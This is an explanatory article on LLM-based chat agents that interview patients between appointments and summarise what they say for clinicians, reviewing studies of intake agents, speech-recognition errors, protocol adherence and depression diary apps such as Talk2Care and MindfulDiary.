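# Chat agents that collect patients' health information and summarise it for clinicians

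## What these agents do and where they fit in care

Some health services use conversational agents, software that converses by speech or text, to collect health information from patients and send a short summary to the doctor, nurse or therapist who looks after them. Recent agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has been trained on text and can hold conversations and write summaries. The clinician decides what to do with the information, and the agent does not treat the patient.

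### One patient from start to finish

Ruth Hallam, an invented patient, is 61. She started amlodipine, a tablet for high blood pressure, five weeks ago and will see her doctor about it on Thursday. On Tuesday evening the agent texts her. It works from a protocol, a set of questions and topics that the clinic's doctors have approved. The protocol covers home blood pressure readings, missed tablets, side effects, and a few symptoms, such as chest pain, that cannot wait until Thursday. If Ruth reported chest pain, the agent would have to escalate, which means passing her to a person who could act at once.

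Ruth has no chest pain. She types that her readings are around 150 over 90 and that her ankles swell by the evening. The agent asks whether the swelling has changed how she takes the tablets. She replies that she skips them on days when she will be on her feet at work. A printed form might have recorded the missed doses, but probably not the reason. She adds that she takes ibuprofen most days for a bad knee.

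The service stores the whole exchange, some forty messages, as the transcript. An LLM condenses it into a five-line digest, which Ruth's doctor reads in the minute before calling her in. The digest covers the readings, the swelling and the skipped tablets, but not the ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure. Researchers call this an omission, meaning that a relevant statement in the transcript is missing from the digest. If the digest reported headaches that Ruth never mentioned, that would be a fabrication. If the agent had not asked about other medicines and Ruth had not thought to bring them up, the ibuprofen would appear in neither the transcript nor the digest, and comparing the two would not reveal the gap. An agent's coverage is the share of clinically relevant items that its questions bring out.

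On Thursday the doctor starts with the skipped tablets, then looks at Ruth's ankles and measures her blood pressure. The doctor also asks, out of habit, what else she is taking, and Ruth mentions the ibuprofen. Afterwards the doctor writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical note named after its four parts.

| Part | What goes in it | Ruth's note |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Ankles swell by evening. Skips amlodipine on work days. Ibuprofen most days for knee pain. |
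| Objective | What the clinician observes or measures | Blood pressure 152/92. Mild swelling of both ankles. |
| Assessment | The clinician's judgement | Blood pressure still high; missed doses and ibuprofen probably contribute. Swelling likely a side effect of amlodipine. |
| Plan | What happens next | Replace amlodipine with indapamide. Paracetamol in place of ibuprofen. Blood test and review in four weeks. |

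Nearly everything the agent could contribute belongs in the top row, because it could not physically examine the patient, for example by pressing on an ankle to check for swelling. A summary with all four headings filled in can therefore look more complete than a text-message conversation could make it.

### The gap between appointments

One reason to use these agents is that clinicians otherwise get little information from patients. Appointments are short, and a patient who has ten minutes to cover five weeks will mostly describe the last few days. Clinicians have long handed out paper diaries to get round this, but many come back blank or with a month of entries written in the waiting room.

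Online questionnaires are easier to collect, but they don't allow follow-up questions. In the e-visits that the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) presents to its members, the patient picks a condition from a list and fills in a questionnaire about symptoms. A clinician who needs to know more can convert the e-visit to a video visit, so follow-up questions, which are often the useful ones, require a live appointment.

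Staff also have to answer patients' calls and messages. The endocrinology division at Duke University receives hundreds of messages a week through its patient portal, many of them administrative. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, the division set up a team of nurses to intercept them all, which moved a substantial workload from the doctors to the nurses. An agent could do some of the asking and sorting as asynchronous care, in which patient and clinician contribute at different times. Trials are needed to establish whether this would reduce the total work or only shift it again.

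### Three uses

Ruth's conversation was an example of intake, in which the agent gathers the patient's history before a visit so that the clinician can spend less of the consultation collecting it. The patient has an appointment and a reason to answer, and the clinician will read the summary within hours or days. The clinician can still ask in person about anything the agent misses, as Ruth's doctor did.

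Follow-up after treatment has no such backstop. The patient is at home, perhaps between rounds of chemotherapy, and the contact is meant to find problems early. Targeted Oncology (2026) described one cancer programme that contacts patients three times a week, twice about clusters of symptoms and once with a broader questionnaire on how they are doing, and refers problems to a nurse or another oncology clinician. Reimagine Care, a company that pairs AI-supported triage with oncology nurses, divides the work into capturing a symptom, understanding it, prioritising, acting and documenting. Caffrey (2026), in *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, reported the argument that symptom monitoring loses much of its benefit when a practice carries out only some of those steps. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells all of the steps, but the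 point seems right, since a summary cannot keep a patient out of hospital if nobody reads it in time.

Psychotherapists ask patients to keep mood diaries, write down troubling thoughts or try out a new behaviour between sessions, and then use the results in the next one. English guidelines recommend 16 to 20 sessions of intensive cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, but patients receive 6.9 on average (Stawarz, Preist and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating the Digital and the Traditional to Deliver Therapy for Depression*). With so few sessions, more of the treatment has to happen between them. An agent can prompt the patient to fill in the diary, ask about the entry, and give the therapist a summary of between-session data, which is what the patient has reported about symptoms, mood, events or treatment since the last session. The conversation with the agent may itself help or harm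 the patient, which is less of a concern when the subject is blood pressure tablets.

These agents are easy to confuse with chatbots and online courses that treat patients on their own. Computerised therapy for depression, for example, involves little or no contact with a therapist, and Stawarz and colleagues cite evidence that its benefits tend to be short-lived and its drop-out rates high. Some in the industry want to go much further. *AI is coming for primary care* (Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive on the prospect of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors", which would leave no clinician to read a summary.

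The other related type of tool transcribes live consultations. One example is Abridge, which records the visit on the clinician's phone and drafts the note, according to a description for staff from WashU IT, the computing service of Washington University in St. Louis. Abridge does not ask the patient questions, so if Ruth had forgotten to mention her ankles and her doctor had not asked, even a perfect transcript would have omitted them.

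### Before language models

Services collected information from patients between appointments well before LLMs. Stawarz and colleagues built an online platform for depression and studied it for 11 months with 17 patients in Bristol. Each patient met their therapist once in person, for up to 90 minutes, and then had up to nine online sessions, mostly by instant message. Between sessions, patients filled in worksheets, including mood diaries and thought records, which help people distinguish thoughts from emotions. Patients chose which completed worksheets to share, partly so they would not have to worry about showing unfinished work.

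Before each full session they also set an agenda and completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its nine questions cover symptoms over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and changes in appetite. Patients score each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), giving a total between 0 and 27, with 10 to 14 indicating moderate depression. The platform graphed these totals. A therapist can see from a fall from 12 to 8 that the patient is doing better, but not what happened in the meantime. The ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so even a fixed form can bring in an answer that someone needs to see the same day.

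The worksheets could not respond to what a patient wrote, so the therapist had to. Programmers had meanwhile tried using scripted chatbots to ask intake questions before medical visits. *Transforming Health Care Through Chatbots for Medical History-Taking and Future Directions* (Hindelang, Sitaru and Zink, 2024) reviewed 18 studies from 2015 to 2023, three of them randomised trials. Some of the chatbots followed a decision tree, in which each answer selects the next stored question. Others compared the patient's words with patterns a programmer had written, or used older language-processing methods to pick symptoms out of free text. None of the techniques in the review is an LLM, so it describes only the earlier approaches.

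Those chatbots did best with questions that have short answers, such as whether a patient's mother had breast cancer. Hindelang and colleagues single out family history as a natural fit, in contrast to undiagnosed symptoms, which people describe in many different ways. In one randomised trial of 30 patients allergic to bee or wasp venom, a chatbot cut history-taking time by 57.3%. Getting people to finish was harder. Of more than 14,000 people who opened a chatbot about hereditary cancer risk, 54.4% went past the consent step and 22.7% finished. A clinic could not rely on a chatbot with that completion rate, although these users were members of the public, and patients with an appointment presumably have more reason to finish.

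The review is a rough guide even to its own period. About a third of the observational studies met fewer than half the criteria on a standard reporting checklist, and the number of observational studies is given as 15 in the abstract and 16 in the text. Hindelang and colleagues set out to exclude stand-alone symptom checkers, yet three of the included studies tested Ada, a symptom-checking app. In one of them, with 450 emergency patients who had abdominal pain, doctors in ordinary consultations were better at diagnosis than the app. That result has little bearing on intake, where the doctor reads what the software collects rather than competing with it. The review also left out conference papers, which is how computing researchers publish much of their work, including the Bristol platform.

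In 2023 researchers began building such agents on LLMs. Early examples were Talk2Care, for older adults at home, and MindfulDiary, for psychiatric patients. PreA, an intake agent, later went into a randomised trial. An LLM can follow up on an answer that no programmer foresaw, as the agent did with Ruth's ankles. It can also write prose for the clinician, whereas a scripted chatbot could mostly list the replies to its own questions. The list was tedious to read, but it kept details such as "ibuprofen" that an LLM's summary can leave out.

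### Use in late 2026

Some health systems now run these agents as a service, though published figures on AI in clinics make them look more common than they are. Much of the confusion concerns Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. Epic has one assistant for clinicians, called Art, and another for patients, called Emmie, which works inside its patient portal, MyChart.

Epic has been promising intake for some time. In March 2025, Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS25* (2025) reported the company's plans for agents that would do more of the work before a visit and summarise the result for patient and physician. Later that year, Epic announced in a post reproduced by The Health Care Blog (2025) that Art was gathering data from Emmie before the appointment. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* listed more clerical pre-visit tasks for Emmie: insurance details,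 medication review and signing documents. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) described the version that health systems adopted in 2026, Ask Emmie, which answers patients' questions with information from the record, the reverse of intake.

In August 2026 Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, described an intake conversation at the company's annual meeting. She said that "Emmie talks with the patient in MyChart ahead of the visit", after which Emmie and Art list possible topics for the physician. Faulkner also mentioned use at more than 300 healthcare organisations, but Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) attributes that number to Art's summaries, which condense existing records without questioning the patient. The pre-visit conversation is part of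 Ergo Visit, a redesigned office appointment that went live on 3 August with four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports five more physicians elsewhere. Epic's own account of the Ochsner pilot describes chart summaries and a tool that listens to the consultation, but does not mention a conversation beforehand. Even if all nine clinicians were receiving topics from Emmie's conversations, its use for intake would still be at the pilot stage.

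Another Ochsner product, Mia, is a clearer case. This primary care agent calls or texts patients between visits. It identifies itself as an AI, checks the patient's date of birth, and asks either about medicines and symptoms or a few questions to prepare for an appointment. On its patient page, *Mia*, Ochsner Health promises that the care team will receive a summary after every conversation. Patients can opt out or ask for a person. At launch, Mia spoke only English and could not take incoming calls. Ochsner does not report how many patients have talked to it.

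Some telephone services now use agents to question callers before they reach triage nurses, who decide how urgently a caller needs care. Infermedica, a company that makes triage software, sells a voice agent that questions callers first and gives the nurse an on-screen summary to use while speaking to the patient (Infermedica, *When AI picks up*). Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That is a large effect for a service short of nurses, but it measures only where calls went, and a nurse still needs to learn quickly when a caller has a fever during chemotherapy.

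Research has not kept pace with these launches. Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical AI agents of all kinds in November and found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective testing in routine practice.

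## How the agent questions the patient

An LLM has no interview plan unless someone writes one. It continues the text it receives, so developers steer it mainly through the prompt, the text given to it before each reply. For a patient interview, the prompt usually contains the protocol, some background on the patient, the conversation so far, and limits on what the agent may say. In Ruth's case, the background had to include that she takes amlodipine, and the agent needed the conversation so far to avoid asking about her ankles twice.

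The agent also has to notice when an answer is too vague to use. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), a paper on generating follow-up questions, gives the example of a patient who writes about stomach trouble with sharp pains and gas. Useful follow-ups include how long the trouble has lasted, whether the pains come with nausea or vomiting, and whether the patient has lost weight without trying. Few patients would think to mention their weight, but unexplained weight loss can be a sign of a serious disease.

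### Talk2Care

Talk2Care, a voice assistant for older adults at home, is an early example that is described in unusual detail. Before building it, Yang, Xu and colleagues (*Talk2Care*, 2023) interviewed ten people aged 65 or over and nine health professionals, five of them physicians. Each group found the other hard to reach. Patients waited on hold, and professionals phoned several times before anyone picked up. Only four of the ten older adults knew how to use a patient portal, and the professionals found portal messages either too short or too long to act on. One patient complained that nurse practitioners "never put down exactly what I say".

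The professionals wanted a summary, access to the original conversation, and an agent that would repeat important information back to the patient. They also agreed that the agent should not give medical advice. Most of the design follows from these requests.

The patient speaks to an Amazon Echo Dot. Amazon's software turns the speech into text, GPT-3.5 writes the next question using a five-part prompt, and the device reads it out. Yang and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 because it replied faster.

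| Part of the prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Patient information | Name, age, living situation, chronic conditions and medical history |
| Conversation protocol | The task, such as a check after surgery, and the questions that go with it |
| System setting | The agent's role: collect health information, give no medical advice, keep the language short and plain |
| Conversation history | Earlier exchanges between the patient and the agent |
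| Response optimisation | Instructions for improving each reply and question |

Talk2Care gives the model the first four parts when a conversation starts and repeats the fifth at every turn, presumably because models tend to follow older instructions less closely.

After an operation, the agent first asks how the patient feels in general and then about pain. If there is pain, it asks how bad it is, where it is, and what makes it worse. In a separate step, the agent repeats any number the patient gives, such as a pain rating of 2, and the patient has to confirm it. This step covers only specific values, so a misheard word elsewhere in the answer can go uncorrected.

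When a patient asks which painkiller to take, the agent replies that it is not a doctor and offers to pass the question to the nurse. It may explain general terms, such as palliative care. In a sample conversation, however, it gave a kind of advice when a patient with a fever asked whether to go to the clinic or stay at home. It told the patient that it was important to consult a healthcare provider.

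The clinician sees the result on a dashboard. GPT-3.5 condenses the conversation into a short list of symptoms, test results and questions for the clinician. The full transcript appears beside the list with important passages highlighted, and a coloured dot marks the patient's risk as low, moderate or high. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the risk levels were right. This is a serious gap, because a nurse who reviews conversations in order of risk will reach a patient wrongly marked "low" only after those marked moderate or high.

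### Talk2Care against leaving a message

The ten older adults returned to test the system by playing two invented patients. Mary, 75, has a cough, a negative Covid test and high blood pressure, and doesn't know whether to go to the clinic. John, 72, had a small knee operation two days ago and has two painkillers to choose from. For each character, participants first left a message for the clinic, as they might today, and then told the agent the same story. All ten completed both conversations.

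They rated the agent on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements on topics such as how easy a product is to learn. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with the scoring reversed for negative statements. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100, which is not a percentage. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual benchmark as a mean of 68 with a standard deviation of 12.5. The ten most popular phone apps average 81, according to *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, a pilot study that used the same scale.

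The ten older adults gave Talk2Care an average usability score of 75.5. Because the group was small and their scores varied, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63 to 88, so the agent might be no easier to use than the average product. The nine professionals gave the dashboard an average of 85.8, which is high even allowing for the small group.

It is less clear whether the agent drew out richer descriptions. Several participants thought so, and one said it had reminded her of something she would have left out of a message. But when participants rated whether it improved their descriptions, the average was 3.4 out of 5, only slightly above the midpoint. Yang and colleagues don't report how many details the messages and the conversations contained. The message also always came first, so participants had already rehearsed the story when they told it to the agent.

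The claim that Talk2Care saves clinicians time has a similar weakness, because it rests on ratings and comments, and nobody timed the professionals. They looked at dashboards for Mary and John, which the researchers had filled with made-up information, and suggested what a nurse or office assistant should do next. They rated Talk2Care 4.4 out of 5 for helping to reduce their work, and six of them described ways it could save time.

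Yang and colleagues did not evaluate the agent's questioning, but two sample conversations give some idea of it. In one, the patient reports a fever, a bad cough, tiredness and a headache. The agent twice offers to tell the doctor but never asks when the fever started, how high it is, or whether the patient is short of breath. Talk2Care was meant to reduce the need for follow-up phone calls, but a clinician would have to call this patient to get the missing details.

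### Measuring coverage

Those missing questions would show up in a measure of coverage. To calculate it, researchers need a reference history, a list of everything relevant that this particular patient could tell. Then:

**Coverage (%) = relevant items elicited ÷ relevant items in the reference history × 100**

Suppose Ruth's reference history has five items: her readings, the swelling, the skipped tablets, her reason for skipping them, and the ibuprofen. The agent's questions brought out the first four, and she volunteered the ibuprofen. Coverage was therefore 80%, because the formula excludes what patients say unprompted. It also counts every item equally, so missing an allergy lowers coverage no more than missing a detail about when a headache is worst.

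*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in a simulation study at Kyoto University. The study used 66 cases, mostly from textbooks, with two for each of 33 common complaints. Two physicians listed the relevant items in each case, and six volunteers without medical training played the patients from scripts. Three raters, apparently other physicians, independently marked which items the chatbot had elicited.

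The chatbot ran on Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough for a laptop, and each case went through four versions of it. Two versions used a detailed prompt for a textbook interview, in which the model would pin down the main symptom, ask about other symptoms, consider possible diagnoses, and then move on to past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol. The other two used a minimal prompt with little more than an instruction to interview the patient one question at a time. The model ran each prompt with and without "thinking", in which it writes out intermediate reasoning that the patient does not see. For comparison, the volunteers also took each case through a multiple-choice symptom checker from Ubie, a Japanese company.

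| Mean coverage (%) | All items | Main complaint | Past illnesses | Family history | Social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, thinking | 72.3 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 45.3 |
| Detailed prompt, no thinking | 59.8 | 77.3 | 36.0 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Minimal prompt, thinking | 60.5 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 19.3 |
| Minimal prompt, no thinking | 54.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Ubie's multiple-choice questions | 51.1 | 62.6 | 94.7 | 3.6 | 11.4 |

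Thinking added 12.5 percentage points with the detailed prompt but only 6.5 with the minimal one, so thinking and the detailed prompt work best together. Without either of them, the LLM did not do significantly better than the multiple-choice questions. A clinic that simply tells a similar model to interview its patients may therefore get no better results than it would with a form.

The strangest figure is the 7.1% for family history. The detailed prompt told the model to ask about it, but with thinking turned off, the model rarely did. This is probably because every interview stopped after 15 turns. The prompt didn't mention this limit and put family history near the end, so a model that asked many questions about the main complaint ran out of turns first. Telling the model how many questions it could ask might help, but Thawinwisan and colleagues did not test this.

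Coverage of social history was low for a different reason. The prompt mentioned only smoking and alcohol, while the checklists also included items such as the patient's occupation. This omission matters, since Ruth skipped her tablets because of her job. Coverage also varied with the complaint, from 78% for palpitations to 46% for nausea and vomiting, which have causes all over the body.

These numbers come from one small model and from volunteers who followed a script. A larger model would probably do better. Real patients are harder to predict because they say more than a script allows and forget things.

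### Keeping to the protocol

A 15-turn interview is short compared with some hospital forms. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 follow-up forms with between 10 and 146 questions. More than half had branches, where one answer determines the next question. The researchers put a whole form into the prompt and had three LLMs interview patients simulated by an LLM.

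All three models handled a ten-question form. On a branching form with 53 questions, Qwen-Plus ended the conversation early 20 times and GPT-4.1 altered questions 18 times. On a simpler 45-question form, GPT-4.1 never finished within the 80-turn limit. Altered wording may not matter in a question about swollen ankles, but it matters a good deal in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, because clinicians can compare scores over time only if the questions stay the same.

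In Liu and colleagues' second system, program code rather than the LLM chooses the next question. The LLM only phrases the question and extracts the answer, and the code has it ask again if the answer is missing. This system recorded answers with steady accuracy on the long forms, where the first approach got worse. It also needed 47% fewer turns on average, largely because it combined related questions.

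The comparison is somewhat biased towards the second system, which could look up example answers from the same simulated patients it then interviewed. Combining questions also has a drawback, because a patient who gets three at once may answer only one. Still, leaving the order of questions to code seems sensible wherever a clinic needs every item, because a program that ticks off questions does not lose its place. The LLMs in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably lose their place less often.

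Other designs fall between a fixed list and a free conversation. *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (2025) describes a question graph for emergency departments that adds and drops branches as the patient answers. MindfulDiary takes psychiatric patients through a conversation in stages. g-AMIE, a Google research agent that leaves all advice to a doctor, uses a three-phase interview.

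### Getting people to say more

Before LLMs, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether better feedback from an agent would keep people working at a written exercise (Burger, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022, *Using a conversational agent for thought recording as a cognitive therapy task*). They recruited 308 people with mild symptoms of depression. A scripted agent named Luca asked them to describe an upsetting situation and what they felt, thought and did. It then asked the same question about each successive thought to work down to an underlying belief, a technique therapists call the downward arrow.

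After each record, one group got a thank-you and a reminder that further records might bring insight. A second group also saw a chart of how many steps they had completed. A third group saw the chart and an automatic interpretation of the beliefs behind their thoughts. In the second session, people could write as many records as they liked, and they wrote 1.62 on average. Those who got richer feedback did not write more records or feel more engaged.

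Burger and colleagues did not compare the length or quality of the records, so feedback might still have improved what people wrote. In the comments, five people said they struggled with the downward arrow and wanted more support, and one wished that Luca "could engage a little more". Luca could only repeat its question, whereas an LLM can refer to what the person has just written.

There is better evidence that follow-up questions of this kind produce fuller answers, although it comes from opinion surveys. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people to different versions of a survey on topics such as the economy and their jobs. In one version, a chatbot could ask for more detail or a more relevant answer, at most once per question. Answers became more detailed and informative, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less.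 Patients might tolerate more questions than survey panellists because they have more at stake, or fewer if they are tired and in pain.

The designer largely decides how many follow-up questions the agent asks. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compared AI and human interviewers in written chats outside healthcare, seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions. The AI collected about 48% more text per minute than the human interviewers, partly because it replied in three seconds and they took 39. In a clinic, the constraint is therefore how many questions patients are willing to answer.

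### Mishearing and leading questions

A voice agent can ask a good question and still record the wrong answer. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025) studied speech recognition in 21 real calls by Dora, an LLM agent that phones patients after cataract surgery, and in 21 mock GP consultations. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words. Transcribing "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding" counts as one wrong word, the same as transcribing "the" as "a".

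Two clinicians judged whether the errors in 298 statements that speech recognition software had transcribed incorrectly would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most would not have, and the word error rate poorly predicted which ones would. The sample left out statements that the software transcribed correctly, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a clinic should expect a dangerous error. Talk2Care's confirmation step would not catch the error in the bleeding example, because the sentence contains no number.

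Some people who tried Talk2Care found that it misheard them or cut them off, though most expected to get used to this. If it interrupts someone who has paused to remember the name of a tablet, that information could still be lost, and the transcript would not show what they had been about to say.

People tend to agree when an agent reads their answers back, even if it has made a mistake. In another version of the survey by Barari and colleagues, the chatbot sorted an answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly, and some respondents accepted a wrong category. A patient asked "You have no bleeding, is that correct?" may likewise say yes out of politeness or inattention. "What bleeding have you noticed, if any?" is safer because the patient has to supply the answer.

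### Real patients

The largest of these tests with people actually seeking care took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients typed to AMIE, a Google research agent, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information and uses it to choose its questions. Before it gives any assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites corrections, which checks much more than repeating a pain score does. It then tells the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, which Talk2Care would not do.

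A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though one physician corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Physicians later rated the transcripts of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments and found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. These results can't be compared directly with the 72% coverage, because the raters scored the quality of each conversation without a reference history for the patient. If a patient took ibuprofen and it never came up, the raters could not have known.

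An agent that picks its protocol from the booking can also ask about the wrong complaint. Two further patients in the study wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their chart. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded, so neither patient could continue. It helps to ask early whether the listed reason is still the main one, and to finish, as Talk2Care does, by asking whether there is anything else. The professionals who tried Talk2Care also wanted more specific protocols, such as ones with questions about bleeding after certain operations.

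This research has included few patients who find it hard to read, type or speak the agent's language. Brodeur and colleagues accepted only patients whose records listed English as their main language and who could use a computer rather than a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more medicines and illnesses to describe.

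Patients who speak instead of typing can still find a question hard to understand. In one Talk2Care conversation, the patient asked for examples of how to rate pain from 1 to 10. The agent explained only that 1 meant no pain and 10 the worst imaginable. One of the professionals suggested storing examples with the question, so that the agent could explain, say, that a 7 is pain that keeps you awake.

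## Diaries and homework between therapy sessions

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. A patient in weekly psychotherapy spends about one of those hours with the therapist, according to *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, a 2026 article on possible uses of chat agents. Therapists set homework so that treatment continues between sessions.

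Suppose a man has stopped speaking in meetings because he is sure his colleagues think he is stupid. His therapist might ask him to write the thought down whenever it comes, with the evidence for and against it, and then to ask one question at his next meeting and note how people react. Asking the question tests his belief in a way that talking about it in therapy can't. The therapist will also learn more from his notes than from what he would remember a week later.

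*Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) lists many other kinds of homework, including sleep logs, breathing exercises, planned activities and gradual exposure to something the patient fears. Meta-analyses have found that patients who do more homework, and do it better, tend to get more out of therapy. Part of that link may exist because patients who are starting to recover have more energy for homework.

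### Why diaries come back empty

Apathy is a symptom of depression, and it makes a diary hard to write without prompts. Before designing their own diary, *MindfulDiary*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2024) interviewed six mental health professionals in South Korea, one of whom had tried paper diaries on a hospital ward. Patients wrote lines such as "I just felt bad today", and staff had to talk to them to learn that something significant had happened, such as a big argument with other patients.

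Therapists don't always keep up with homework either. Wang and colleagues describe records scattered across worksheets, handwritten notes and whatever the patient reports in the session. Therapists lose track of what they assigned and whether the patient did it, and more urgent matters often leave no time to discuss it. Patients have little reason to keep filling in a diary if their therapist repeatedly forgets to ask about it.

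An agent could help with both problems. When a patient types that today was bad, the agent can ask what happened. It also stores every answer with its date and can summarise a month of answers for the therapist. In *There is a Place for it*, a 2026 interview study of practitioners' views on AI, one therapist said it would be "really helpful" in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to see patterns in what patients write between sessions.

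### MindfulDiary

Kim and colleagues, a team that included psychiatrists, built MindfulDiary for outpatients with major depression. The patient talks to a phone app about their day, and the psychiatrist sees the results on a dashboard. GPT-4 writes the agent's side of the conversation, which has three ordinary stages and one for emergencies.

| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Rapport building | Chats about the patient's day and volunteers small pieces of information to encourage the patient to do the same |
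| Exploration | Asks open questions about feelings and thoughts, and closed ones to pin down details |
| Wrap-up | Checks whether the patient has anything left to say |
| Sensitive topic | Responds to any mention of suicide or self-harm with sympathy, asks how serious the thoughts are, and urges the patient to contact a hospital or helpline if there is a plan |

The researchers worried that the model would overlook some instructions in a single long prompt covering all four stages, so they split the work between two GPT-4 modules. Each time the patient sends a message, the dialogue analyser reads the whole conversation, writes a one-paragraph summary and recommends a stage. The response generator then receives the summary, the last three exchanges and the instructions for that stage only, and writes the reply. If the patient says goodnight, for example, the analyser recommends the wrap-up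 stage and the generator does not receive the instructions for exploration.

This arrangement is looser than the one in the system for long hospital forms, where program code chooses each question. It suits a diary, which has no fixed list of items to complete, but it relies on an LLM to detect when a conversation has become dangerous. If the analyser misses a veiled reference to suicide, the generator keeps asking about the patient's day, and the psychiatrists do not receive the instant notification that the sensitive topic stage sends.

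After three exchanges, the app turns the conversation into a first-person diary entry, which the patient can edit before or instead of talking further. One patient said that his father had praised a cake he had made, and that he had felt tired and a bit disappointed while making it. The app produced a well-ordered paragraph about how the father's praise had turned a difficult day into a joyful one. Patients can correct the whole entry, which is a broader check than Talk2Care's confirmation of numbers. This check works only if patients make corrections, and Kim and colleagues do not report how often they did.

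The dashboard shows when and how much the patient wrote, and graphs their scores on a modified PHQ-9 that they complete before each conversation. Each diary entry appears on its own card, and the psychiatrist can open the full conversation behind it. GPT-4 also summarises the main events and emotions over any period the psychiatrist selects, and a word cloud beside the summary shows the patient's most frequent words. The paper describes no step in which patients check these wider summaries, but psychiatrists see a warning that the summaries may contain mistakes.

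### Four weeks of diaries

Thirty-six outpatients started using MindfulDiary and 28 completed the four-week study. They were aged 12 to 28, with an average age of 17.6. The other eight ran out of time or interest and broke the study's rule against missing four days in a row. Participants received a weekly payment regardless of how much they wrote, and a reminder if they missed three days.

The 28 participants wrote 501 entries, about 18 each, and 22 of them used the app more often than every other day. Sessions averaged seven minutes. The length of the entries and the time spent writing them did not fall significantly over the four weeks. This is good engagement for people with depression, but the figures exclude the eight who stopped, and a clinic would have to plan for them too. The reminders and payments may also have encouraged some of the 28 to continue.

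Most replies were short, with a median of 20 Korean syllables, so the detail useful to a psychiatrist came from follow-up questions. One 19-year-old first wrote that she felt pathetic. When asked more, she said that she was exhausted and stressed, then that the stress came from her dormitory, her friends and the future, and then that her friends worried her most. She finally explained that she felt lonely because she thought people were talking behind her back and leaving her out.

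The agent also suggested ideas to patients. In one conversation, a patient said she disliked studying but was working hard to get into the college she wanted. The agent suggested that studying could be seen as an investment for the future, and she replied, "Right, studying is an investment for the future." Kim and colleagues count such fresh perspectives among the app's benefits, and patients liked them. But a psychiatrist might read in a summary that this patient regards studying as an investment, when the idea came from the agent and she only agreed with it. By moving slightly from collecting information towards giving therapy, the agent made the information harder to interpret.

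### What the psychiatrists did with them

Five psychiatrists checked the dashboard each morning while reviewing the charts of that day's patients. They spent about 5 to 10 minutes on each patient's diary. Most started with the PHQ-9 graph, then read the summaries of events and emotions, and opened the conversations if something had risen or fallen sharply. At this rate, a psychiatrist with 20 such patients in a day would need at least an hour and 40 minutes.

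They thought the diaries gave them information that appointments did not. One was pleased to find good days in them, because patients rarely come to a psychiatrist to report that they are doing well, and some return of pleasure is an encouraging sign in depression. Another hoped the entries would show why a patient had stopped taking a medicine. A third pointed out that the agent could ask questions that are awkward for a psychiatrist to ask. For example, if a patient complains bitterly about her mother, a psychiatrist who asks whether her mother was ever kind may seem to be taking sides.

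The psychiatrists also had three worries, the first being that the summaries leave out tone and pace. In a mental status examination, psychiatrists assess how a patient speaks as well as what the patient says, but a GPT-4 summary reads the same whether the patient typed quickly or took a minute over each word.

They also wondered whether some patients would exaggerate. One participant had asked his psychiatrist, "Have you seen what I wrote?" The remark seems harmless, and the researchers saw no sign of exaggeration in the study. But one psychiatrist feared that some people, particularly those with borderline personality disorder, might use the diary to pressure clinicians or parents. Experiments on what people disclose to an agent are better evidence on this question than a single remark.

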